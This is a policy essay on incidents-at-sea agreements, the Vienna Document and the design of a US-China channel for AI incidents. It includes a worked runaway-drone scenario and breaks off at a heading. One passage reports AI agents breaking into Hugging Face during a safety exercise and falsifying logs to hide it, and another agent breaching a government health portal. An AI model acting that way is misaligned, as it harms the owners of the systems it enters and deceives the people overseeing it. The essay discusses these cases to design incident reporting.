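American and Soviet crews harassed each other for much of the 1960s. *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai, 2003) lists the usual methods: dangerous manoeuvres, low passes by aircraft, mock attacks, and searchlights aimed at the other ship's bridge. In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low over the carrier *Essex*, turned for another run and crashed into the sea, killing its crew.

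The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think the Soviet Union accepted mainly because it feared that an incident would escalate. A Soviet exercise in 1970 had involved more than 200 vessels, so a single collision could have drawn in many ships. A Soviet interpreter said privately that his admirals worried about the skill of their young captains far from home. By then Soviet intelligence ships were also patrolling off American coasts, where they were as easy to harass as American ships were near the Soviet Union.

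Naval staffs negotiated the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement in only two sessions of nine days each, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two navies' leaders signed it in Moscow in May 1972, during President Richard Nixon's visit.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the agreement, ships must steer to avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations and avoid manoeuvring where sea traffic is heavy. A ship watching another must keep a safe distance, though the agreement does not specify how far. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges. Pilots may not simulate attacks either, or perform aerobatics over ships. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks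 to nonmilitary vessels.

During the first year, the two navies also worked out special signals so that captains who did not share a language could tell each other what they were about to do. If a crew broke the rules, the offended navy complained through its attaché in the other capital. Delegations led by naval officers then reviewed the cases each year, meeting alternately in the two countries.

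The reviews depended on candour. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, quotes Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel instructing the American delegation in 1973 not to posture, to show no interest in secrets, and to be ready to admit that the Russians could be right. American staff stamped the review papers "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". An American diplomat who attended in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promising to punish him, which the admiral could hardly have done in front of reporters.

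The agreement came under strain after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan worsened relations. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022).

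The agreement was tested more severely in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner near Sakhalin Island and the Soviet navy then tried to disrupt American and Japanese recovery work. The US Navy protested under the agreement. Its Pacific commander later recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out", and said they stopped.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Winkler writes that incidents "dropped off substantially" during the first decade. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said their frequency was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Neither statement comes with yearly counts, and Lehman was speaking for one of the two navies that ran the agreement. Incidents continued. A review of Winkler's book, Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, says he lists over 300 reportable ones since 1972. That total includes encounters with the Chinese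 navy, so it cannot show how well the Soviet agreement worked.

Even good counts of incidents would not show whether the agreement reduced them. Redden and Saunders report that incidents fell markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before there was an agreement, then rose again with the large Soviet exercise of 1970. The numbers evidently depended on how many ships were at sea and what their governments wanted them to do. The agreement also coincided with a general improvement in relations, which might have led the two navies to act with more restraint anyway. Once crews have a form for reporting incidents, they may also report things they would previously have ignored.

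The 1983 episode is better evidence than the totals. The Soviet navy backed off after a complaint through the agreed channel, and relations were terrible at the time, so better relations cannot explain the change. But this is one case, and the witnesses are American. The agreement probably reduced dangerous behaviour, mainly because officers on both sides had to explain any such behaviour every year to people they knew.

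The annual meetings were also unusually durable. After a Soviet soldier killed an American major in East Germany, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger delayed the 1985 review from May to November, but it still took place. American and Russian officers were still meeting in May 2021, after missing the previous year because of the pandemic, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

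### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

The 1972 rules apply on and over the high seas. In June 1989 the chiefs of the American and Soviet armed forces signed a second agreement that also covers troops on land and aircraft near borders. Its text, United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), deals with four peacetime dangers:

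- entering the other country's territory by accident or because of events beyond anyone's control;
- using a laser in a way that could injure people or damage equipment;
- hampering the other side's forces in a "Special Caution Area", a region that both governments have agreed to treat with extra care;
- interfering with the other side's command and control networks in a way that could cause harm.

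The agreement specifies who must contact whom for each danger. A crew that strays across a border must keep trying to reach the other side's forces, which must reply with instructions and whatever help they can give. The crew then leaves or goes to a place the other side names. Annexes list radio frequencies for ships, aircraft and ground vehicles, and signals for crews who cannot make themselves understood. A Joint Military Commission meets at least once a year to review compliance.

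Officials told the Los Angeles Times in 1989 that the agreement covered only unintentional acts (*Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*). That restriction made it easier to sign, since neither side had to give up a deliberate policy. But a government has to decide whether the other side acted on purpose before it knows whether the procedure applies. The 1972 rules avoid this problem because a mock attack breaks them whatever the pilot intended.

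### The American and Chinese texts

The United States and China have borrowed from the form and wording of the 1972 agreement in stages. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up confidential annual consultations on safety at sea but contained few rules and left out the 1972 agreement's signals. Winkler, who advised the American delegation, explains in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the Americans did not want "incidents at sea" in the title because it sounded like the Cold War. According to Redden and Saunders, the Americans then expected to discuss procedures for avoiding collisions, while the Chinese wanted to talk about wider political and military issues.

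In April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan Island. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, concludes that the 1998 agreement apparently did nothing to prevent or resolve the accident. The two militaries suspended contacts for more than a year.

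The ministries agreed more detailed rules in two memoranda in November 2014. One provides for notice of major military activities. The other sets rules for encounters, including a ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns, torpedo tubes or fire-control radars. It also adopts a set of ship-to-ship signals that 21 Pacific navies had endorsed that April. Negotiators ran out of time to cover encounters between aircraft, which *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, on Andrew Erickson's website, called the most important safety issue between the two armed forces. In September 2015 they added an annex on air encounters.

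| Text | Signed by | Rules for encounters | How crews communicate | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, US-Soviet | Navy leaders, on behalf of their governments | Detailed, for ships and aircraft at sea | International and special signals | Annual, led by the navies |
| 1989, US-Soviet | Chiefs of the armed forces, on behalf of their governments | Four dangers, on land, at sea and in the air | Listed frequencies, signals and phrases | Joint commission, at least annual |
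| 1998, US-China | Defence ministries | Few | No signals of its own | Annual meeting and working groups |
| 2014 and 2015, US-China | Defence ministries | Detailed, for ships and later aircraft | Signals shared with other Pacific navies | Through the 1998 mechanism |

Meetings under the 1998 agreement continue. On 28 and 29 May 2026, officers from the US Pacific Fleet, Pacific Air Forces and Coast Guard met Chinese counterparts in Honolulu, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026). According to the Chinese navy's statement in Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026), the two sides assessed how they had carried out the encounter rules since their 2025 meeting. In the same statement, the navy objected to American "close-in reconnaissance".

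Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that in November the two sides combined the year's second working group with the annual meeting and settled the topics for 2027. They did not announce those topics. Reuters' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says* reports that officers at the previous year's autumn meeting, also in Hawaii, discussed "typical cases" of encounters, much as the American and Soviet navies used to do.

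### Why the American and Chinese rules are weaker

Doshi (2020), in *Improving Risk Reduction and Crisis Management in US-China Relations*, judges most of these arrangements substantially weaker than the US-Soviet ones they copy, partly because they are less binding. Winkler notes that navy leaders signed the 1972 agreement on behalf of their heads of government, whereas the agreements with China are between two ministries. China's leaders have repeatedly ordered their ministry to break off contact, including in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The maritime meetings did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays a South China Morning Post report.

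Another difference is that the Pentagon and the Chinese military now publish accusations about close encounters within days, often with video. Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would ever admit to bad flying by one of his pilots once the accusations are public.

Critics also point out that the Chinese texts have no means of enforcement. But the 1972 agreement had no penalties either, and a side that broke it faced only a complaint and an uncomfortable meeting.

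Redden and Saunders offer the most convincing explanation. They argue that the rules are good enough and that China sometimes chooses not to follow them. China wants American surveillance ships and aircraft to stay out of its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, while the United States regards those waters as open to all navies. Chinese crews can make surveillance more dangerous in the hope that the Americans will leave. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, but more about national security.

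Events since that study appeared in 2012 support it. The 2014 and 2015 texts added the missing signals and details, but dangerous encounters continued. Chinese experts blame the American operations themselves. A commentary from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, says that most encounters are safe but that close-range American missions undermine the existing rules.

Some Americans oppose a full incidents-at-sea agreement with China. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* sets out the arguments that it would raise the Chinese navy's standing and that the two countries' views of the law of the sea cannot be reconciled. The legal objection is serious. The objection about standing overlooks a reason the older US-Soviet agreement worked. An American captain who attended the reviews held under that agreement thought the Soviet navy valued them because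 they set it apart from the other Soviet services, so it had something to lose if the agreement ended.

### The Vienna Document

European states instead focused on exchanging information about their armies. Under the Vienna Document, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and the United States, exchange data every year on their forces, major weapons and defence plans. They announce exercises of 9,000 or more troops 42 days ahead and invite observers to the largest ones. They also accept a limited number of inspections. The current version dates from 2011.

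The document has a procedure for unannounced troop movements. A state worried by unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to reply. If the worried state is not satisfied with the answer, it can request a meeting, which all members may attend.

Ukraine used this procedure on 11 February 2022 to ask Russia to explain the forces gathered near Ukraine's borders. Russia did not provide the explanation in time and stayed away from the meetings that followed. It launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February, and in 2023 it stopped supplying its annual data.

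The procedure could not restrain a government that had decided to attack, and its designers never claimed it could. It did put Russia's silence on the official record, although satellite pictures and published American intelligence had already given other governments stronger warnings. A state with innocent intentions can use the same procedure to prove them quickly.

Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, wants states to adapt measures from the document for military AI. He works for the OSCE and accepts that members are unlikely to amend the text while Russia is at war with Ukraine, so he proposes voluntary measures. States would include AI projects, budgets and doctrines in their exchanges on defence planning, and senior officers would discuss them at the OSCE's existing seminars on doctrine. If an AI-enabled system behaves in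 unintended ways, states would use the document's rules on hazardous incidents, which already provide for contact points. They would also demonstrate new AI-equipped weapons to each other, as they are already supposed to do with other major new weapons.

His proposal concentrates on hardware because software is hard to inspect. He argues that if a country sends self-navigating drones to patrol a border, its neighbour may care more about why they are there than about how well their software works. He cites the sixteen voluntary measures on cyber security that the OSCE adopted between 2013 and 2016 as a precedent.

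The argument holds for a planned deployment. Visitors who watched an armoured vehicle steer itself round a test track would learn that the army has such vehicles and what it wants them for. They would learn little about what the vehicle does when its sensors fail, which a neighbouring country will want to know once one has crossed the border. The proposal also leaves out warships and nuclear command systems, which the Vienna Document does not cover, so it would do more for European armies than for American and Chinese forces in the Pacific.

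### When nobody is on board

All these agreements assume that a person is in charge of each ship, aircraft or vehicle. The 1989 agreement, for example, requires "personnel" to keep trying to make contact after an accidental border crossing, and defines a commander as an individual with authority over the craft. An officer controlling a drone remotely could meet that definition. If the drone has lost its radio link, however, the officer can still call the other side but cannot make the drone follow their instructions. The agreement excuses events beyond anyone's control and unintentional acts by personnel, and a software fault fits neither category well.

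Whether an aircraft has a crew also affects how much risk the other side will take. In March 2023 Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and one of them struck its propeller, according to the US military. Russia denied any contact. The Reaper had a remote pilot, but a fighter pilot has less reason for caution when nobody is aboard the other aircraft. But losing a machine is also easier to tolerate than losing a crew. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Donald Trump called off strikes on the country and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate. Uncrewed craft may therefore cause more incidents, though each may be less likely to start a war.

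The intentions behind an autonomous craft's movements are also harder to read. Military pilots have intercepted each other for decades and know roughly what an ordinary approach looks like. An autonomous boat might turn sharply towards a frigate because it is attacking, because it is avoiding a fishing net, or because its software has mistaken the frigate for a buoy. If a hundred boats run the same program, they may all make the same mistake at once, and it would look very much as if they had been ordered to turn.

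An agreement also has to settle who is responsible for an incident. The Soviet admiral could promise to punish his pilot, but when a navigation program fails, the fault might lie with the company that wrote it, the unit that installed an update or the commander who sent the boat into unfamiliar waters. A government could also order a provocation and call it a malfunction. The agreement should therefore make the owner answerable for what the craft does, whatever the cause. This is closer to the 1972 model than to the 1989 one, and the other side would not have to prove intent or examine the software.

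### Possible terms for autonomous craft

*AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists on military technology, proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Its terms could draw on the older texts, but each would have drawbacks.

The simplest idea is to mark uncrewed vessels with a light, a painted symbol or a radio beacon, so that other crews do not read their silence as a threat. But crews might be more willing to ram or seize a marked vessel, knowing that they would hurt nobody. A government could also put the mark on a crewed boat as a disguise. A fixed symbol showing how a vessel is controlled would soon be inaccurate, because many craft can switch between remote control and autonomy mid-voyage. A mark that gives only the owner and a radio frequency for reaching a human controller would avoid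 this problem and still help a worried captain.

Signals could build on the codes that navies already use. An autonomous boat could broadcast that it is about to turn or has lost its link, and it could respond to a hail in a standard way, such as slowing down. But an opponent could then stop a patrol by hailing it, or steer it with false signals. Broadcasting also reveals a craft's position, which defeats the purpose of a surveillance drone. Navies would accept a duty to acknowledge a hail and alert a human controller more readily than a duty to obey, but even that duty could apply only to craft operating openly in peacetime.

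No-go areas would keep autonomous craft away from places where a mistake would be most dangerous, such as the approaches to a nuclear submarine base. Governments could agree them through the procedure for the Special Caution Areas of 1989, in which either side could propose an area, the other could refuse, and either could later withdraw. Between the United States and China, one objection is that Beijing would propose the waters it already wants American forces to leave. Washington would see any agreed line as a concession on the law of the sea. An enemy could also use a list of sensitive places to decide where to look. Chai, who wrote about the Taiwan Strait as an officer in Taiwan's navy, suggested rules for disputed waters that leave each side's legal claims untouched, and minimum distances for approaching ships and aircraft. A minimum distance around each warship would move with the ship,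 so nobody would have to draw a line on a map.

The 1972 agreement, with its three to five days' warning, already provides a basis for giving notice of tests. Such notice would cover trials of armed or swarming craft in international waters, where another navy might mistake a rehearsal for an attack. In the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, Kahl suggested something similar for exercises. Armed forces will rightly object that announcements attract spy ships, but live-fire trials usually require a public warning to shipping anyway, so adding that the craft are autonomous would reveal fairly little. Notice of software updates would not work, because there are too many of them and outsiders could not tell which ones matter.

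The United States and China could try any of this without a new treaty. They have already added one annex to their encounter memorandum since signing it, and they could add another on uncrewed craft. The working group could prepare for this in 2027 by adding a drone encounter to its typical cases and asking each delegation whom the nearest captain should have called. An annex would not change China's view of American surveillance, and crews might deliberately break its rules, as they have broken the existing ones. It would be most useful in encounters that neither government planned, which are the kind that faulty software is likely to cause.

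## Designing a channel for AI incidents

If a country loses control of an uncrewed boat at night, it has to warn the other country, and someone there has to be awake to read the warning. The channel the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could carry such a message, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) covered it in a single sentence. Officials still have to decide which events call for a message, who sends and receives it, what it contains, and how the reader knows it is genuine. They also have to set time limits, agree on how the receiver must reply, and plan how to review each case. Washington and Moscow settled many of these questions during the Cold War, in two different ways.

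### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach President John F. Kennedy in full. By the end of the crisis, Radio Moscow was broadcasting Khrushchev's replies because that was faster. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva to set up a direct communications link, which opened that August.

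The hotline was a set of teleprinters, machines that typed out incoming text, in the Pentagon and in Moscow. Films usually show it as a red telephone. A cable carried the messages through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and each side translated the messages it received.

Written messages are slower than phone calls, but they give a leader time to consult advisers, and both governments can study the same words. On the phone, a leader has to react at once, through an interpreter who is also under pressure, and either side can misjudge the other's tone of voice. AI adds another reason to prefer text, because software can now imitate a president's voice.

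Operators encrypted each message with a tape of random characters that they used only once. The embassies delivered the tapes, so a message that decoded properly had almost certainly come from the other government. The operators also exchanged test messages every hour, day and night, so they would quickly notice a broken line.

The memorandum did not list events that required a message, and it did not require a reply. That suits a president trying to prevent a war, but it is less useful to a duty officer dealing with a broken boat, who could hardly justify waking two heads of state.

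### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In the early 1980s, US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres where American and Soviet officers would work together to keep crises from turning nuclear. The Reagan administration wanted something more modest. Under a September 1987 agreement, each government opened and staffed its own centre to exchange notices. According to War on the Rocks, the American centre was in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defense.

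Most of the centres' work is routine. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile launch, stating the planned date, launch area and impact area. Later treaties added notices about moving, converting and destroying weapons. Under New START alone, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023, or nearly six a day. The messages follow fixed formats, so a watch officer can find the important facts without waiting for a polished translation. Because staff use the forms every day, they also do not have to look for them in an emergency.

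In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' role to cyber incidents and set up three separate links. Technical teams could exchange data on malicious software, the centres could send formal notices and questions about incidents, and a voice line connected a senior White House official with a counterpart at Russia's Security Council. An AI channel needs similarly separate links, because engineers, duty officers and presidential advisers have different questions for their counterparts.

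In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) sees the centres as a useful model because filling in a short form makes a government think about its own procedures. She also points out an important limit, which is that governments use the centres to send notices about their own missiles and bombers, which they understand and control, whereas the most advanced AI systems belong to companies.

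### The proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body for the subject. It would have four functions:

- agreeing definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
- setting up procedures for incident notification;
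- consulting after an incident and reviewing it.

Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group led by representatives appointed by the American and Chinese governments. Under it, subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cyber security specialists would cover military and non-military matters. They take the format from the 1998 maritime agreement between the two countries' defence ministries. They argue that dialogues between the two countries survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both governments gain something.

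They want to introduce the body in phases. It makes sense to start with definitions, because the American and Chinese glossaries define "loss of control" differently. But the governments should not wait until every term is agreed before exchanging telephone numbers and test messages, which require no shared theory of AI.

For military AI in the physical world, Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels, including the maritime agreement and the Defense Telephone Link, a line between the two defence ministries. The two countries would then report a hacking agent through one system and a runaway boat through another. An earlier paper from the same institute, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, provisionally recommends a voluntary, civilian-run channel whose notices give technical facts and leave out accusations and intelligence.

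| Decision | 1963 hotline | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Institute's proposals | Channel agreed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message | A leader's choice | Events that agreements list | Urgent incidents that need a large-scale response | "AI incidents", without a definition |
| Who sends and receives | Leaders, through operators | Watch officers | Civilian agencies with technical support; defence channels for physical military incidents | Not announced |
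| What it contains | Free text | Mostly fixed formats | Technical facts on a standard form | Not announced |
| How fast | As soon as operators can send it | Each agreement sets its own limit | Faster than existing lines | "Promptly", according to Bessent |
| What follows | Whatever the leaders decide | Regular meetings of the two centres | Consultation and review | Not announced |

The gaps in the last column are large. Before the September summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The published text did not include that national security limit. In November, Bessent said either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes'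 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported a week later that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The leaders had also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. Neither government has said which of the two arrangements would handle a military AI failure.

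### Testing a threshold on two incidents

The threshold for using the channel needs to be high enough to keep out trivial notices but low enough to let warnings through when they are most useful. Two incidents from 2026 show how hard it is to set. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that in July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

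Experts have suggested at least three thresholds. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected governments to concentrate on events that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system mistakenly launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property so badly that it requires an urgent, large-scale response.

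If the Australian portal had belonged to China's health ministry, Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to notify Beijing. Read literally, it would also have required Washington to report American agents attacking an American company, and every program that got past a login page. Neither of the other thresholds would clearly have applied, because nobody has reported that the breach shut anything down or put lives at risk. But a Chinese official who found an American agent among government health records would worry less about the damage than about who had sent it. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Christopher LaRoche as writing that it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that a deliberate attack was not under way.

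The threshold should therefore include the risk of mistaken identity. A government would send an urgent notice when an AI system under its jurisdiction acts outside its owner's authority and either threatens serious harm in the other country or reaches that country's government, armed forces or critical infrastructure. The hypothetical breach of a Chinese ministry would qualify, but the attack on Hugging Face would not, based on what has been reported. The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 would have qualified once Americans had boarded the vessel. Before then, it was an internal error that no government would disclose voluntarily.

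Less urgent events could go into a regular exchange. Tsinghua CISS suggests organising the wider dialogue around the three categories of the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by nonstate actors, malfunctions, and systemic risks. A malfunction or theft can produce an event with a time and place. Systemic risks, such as growing dependence on a few models, rarely do, so officials should discuss them at meetings.

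### Why companies have to report first

A government cannot warn others about an incident it has not heard of. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Even if OpenAI had told the US government immediately, a US warning to other governments would have come a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

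According to Al-Sayed, the US government only encourages companies to give it their models for testing, and some of the recent hacking incidents became known only because companies reported themselves. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but they report to a state emergency office and normally have 15 days to do so. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, assesses the security of models before release. This gives the Chinese government more contact with its companies than the US government has, although an assessment before release cannot show what an agent does afterwards.

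A federal rule would need a short reporting deadline that starts when a company suspects its system was involved in an incident, since proof can take weeks. It should also name the office that receives the report. Al-Sayed warns that messages between governments can draw attention away from failures the developer is responsible for. Notifying Beijing should therefore not change the company's liability at home.

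Experts disagree about whether to wait for domestic reporting rules before building the channel. Triolo puts domestic reporting first. Elmgren and Koh accept that poor information at home could cause confusion, but would start building the channel anyway because both the channel and the reporting rules will take time. They are right about military systems, since the armed forces operate these and will usually notice a failure before the manufacturer does. For commercial agents, a channel without compulsory reporting would mostly carry information already in the news.

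### Who sits at each end

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies or pairs of bodies that help govern advanced AI, including the State Department, the Treasury and the National Security Agency. None is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for talks with a rival about reducing risk. China has a similar problem, with at least eight organisations involved.

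Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead, because it already runs the American risk reduction centre, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests companies' models, provide the expertise. The foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration would be their Chinese counterparts. The risk reduction centre has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy, and an AI centre could similarly pair a diplomat with a technical deputy.

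Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. But a message about a runaway boat then has to pass from one navy through diplomats on both sides to the other navy. In January 1995 Norway told its neighbours, including Russia, that it would launch a research rocket, but nobody passed the notice to the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. A civilian watch office therefore needs a naval officer on every shift and a direct line to the fleet. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, so the watch officers also need a rule for when to alert them.

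### A runaway vessel, minute by minute

In a hypothetical incident, a navy operates an uncrewed surveillance vessel in international waters, 60 nautical miles from another country's naval base. A software update has introduced a navigation fault. At 02:10 the vessel leaves its patrol area and heads for the base at 12 knots. It will enter the other country's territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast, at 06:10 and reach the base an hour later.

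| Time | What should happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | The controller notices and orders the vessel to stop, but it does not respond | He restarts the link six times before telling anyone |
| 02:35 | He calls the duty officer, who opens the form | The officer asks an admiral for permission to send it |
| 02:55 | The first notice goes out | Engineers want to find the cause first |
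| 03:05 | A person at the other end confirms reading it | Only a machine has acknowledged it |
| 03:25 | The warning reaches the base and the nearest ships | It sits in a ministry's inbox |
| 03:55 | The owner sends a new position, and the receiver checks it by radar | The figures do not match |
| 06:10 | A patrol boat disables the vessel as it crosses the line | The crew never saw the notice and assumes an attack |

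The first notice could have numbered fields, like those of the risk reduction centres, and both navies could translate the fixed wording in advance:

1. Urgent notice, first message, 02:55. All times are UTC.
2. One uncrewed vessel of our navy has not obeyed commands since 02:25.
3. At 02:50 our radar showed it 52 nautical miles south-east of your naval base, heading for the base at 12 knots. It may enter your territorial sea at about 06:10.
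4. It is grey and 12 metres long, with the number 31 on both sides and a flashing yellow light.
5. It carries cameras and a radar. It has no weapons or explosives on board.
6. We do not know the cause.
7. We are repeating the order to stop. One crewed ship is following and will stay at least 24 nautical miles from your coast. We have no other craft heading towards you.
8. Please keep your ships 500 metres away. If the vessel enters your territorial sea, you may disable it. We ask you to return it.
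9. The duty officer is on this line and will send an update by 03:55.

The form has no field for intentions. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal each other's trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of" helping their companies, and ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* notes that neither trusts the other to judge intent. A sender could claim to mean no harm whether or not it was true, so the reader would learn nothing from the claim. The reader can check a reported position on radar within minutes, but the position has to come from a source other than the vessel, because a vessel with a navigation fault may report the wrong one and the mismatch would look like a lie.

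Most of the delay is likely to be on the owner's side. The controller hopes to fix the fault before anyone finds out, and his superiors want an explanation before they admit to anything. Requiring the first notice within 30 minutes of the controller losing command of the vessel, and letting the duty officer send it alone, would deal with both. Permission to disable the vessel will be harder to get, because the other navy could then examine its software. There is some precedent for returning such a craft, as the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines in December 2016 and gave it back five days later.

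The existing defence line would be too slow here. Setting up a call on it takes 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. If the duty officer asked for one at 02:55, the vessel would reach the base nearly 44 hours before the two sides could speak. The two militaries' working group on crisis communication could add an emergency procedure that avoids this delay.

### When the reader does not believe the notice

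Encryption and keys exchanged in person can prove that a notice came from the right office, but not that it is true. The recipient's confidence in the notice should depend on how often an attacker would send the same message. Let *a* be the share of accidents in which the owner sends a notice, and *b* the share of attacks in which the attacker sends a false notice.

odds of an accident after the notice = odds before the notice × (a / b)

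Suppose an officer at the base starts with a 20% suspicion of an attack, so the odds of an accident are four to one. If owners report 90% of accidents and attackers would fake a notice 30% of the time, receiving a notice raises the odds to twelve to one and lowers the suspicion to about 8%. If the form demands details that an attacker would not want to reveal, the rate of fake notices might fall to 5%, and the suspicion to just over 1%. These figures are invented, but with any figures, a notice leaves the odds unchanged if an attacker is as likely to send it as an honest owner.

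However, once owners usually report accidents, a vessel that arrives without a report looks more suspicious than it would have before the channel existed. With the first set of figures, the estimated probability of an attack would rise from 20% to 64%. The risk of mistaking an accident for an attack is greatest when the owner has not yet noticed the fault, so governments that set up a channel also have to monitor their uncrewed craft more closely.

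### A false notice as cover for an attack

An attacker could try to exploit the procedure by falsely reporting a malfunction, so that the base holds its fire while an armed boat comes within range. It could also use a harmless boat to draw patrol ships away from the real target. Such deception would damage the channel, but that would not deter a government that had already decided on war.

The best protection is for the receiver to give up nothing by reading a notice, so a notice should never oblige the receiver to hold fire or stand down forces. The notice should cover only the craft it lists, so that a second boat behind the first gets no benefit from it. A sender who gives an accurate position, course and description, and permission to disable the craft, gives up most of the surprise an attacker wants. The receiver should be more suspicious of a notice that leaves out any of these.

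The number of craft also matters. One stray boat is a believable accident, but a hundred boats approaching a base are an emergency whatever the notice contains, even if a shared software fault sent them there. To avoid this, owners should give each craft a separate way to stop, such as a timer that cuts the engine when the radio link fails.

Small abuses are more likely than a surprise attack. A navy could stage malfunctions to watch how a rival's patrols respond, or to bring its cameras close to a base. The receiver could also pretend to doubt an honest notice in order to keep the boat. A single case would rarely prove either abuse, but several similar cases would be hard to explain away.

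### Replies and reviews

The receiver must reply promptly but does not have to accept the explanation. A person should confirm within ten minutes that they have read the notice. Within another half hour, the receiver should say whether it can see the vessel, which of its ships or aircraft are approaching, and what else it needs to know. It should also say when it considers the incident over, so that the owner knows whether its crewed ship can safely come closer.

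The two sides could then review the case in a closed meeting within 30 days, perhaps in the working group under the 1998 maritime agreement. Both should bring their logs. If the notice left at 02:55 but reached the patrol boat at 05:40, the entries in between will show who held it up. The owner should explain the fault in general terms and say what it has changed, without handing over code. The receiver should explain any shots it fired.

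The two sides should also keep a joint count of notices by type of craft and type of fault. If the same type of vessel strays towards the same base three times in a year, the owner should keep vessels of that type in port until it can explain why this keeps happening, and reporting another software update should not count as an explanation.

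## Keeping crisis channels in use when relations worsen

A notice about a runaway vessel only helps if the other side accepts it. In several of the worst moments between the United States and China since 1999, a senior American official tried to call and nobody in Beijing would talk. Few people have attributed this to faulty equipment. By contrast, American and Soviet leaders used their hotline during two wars in the Middle East.

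### The hotline in 1967 and 1973

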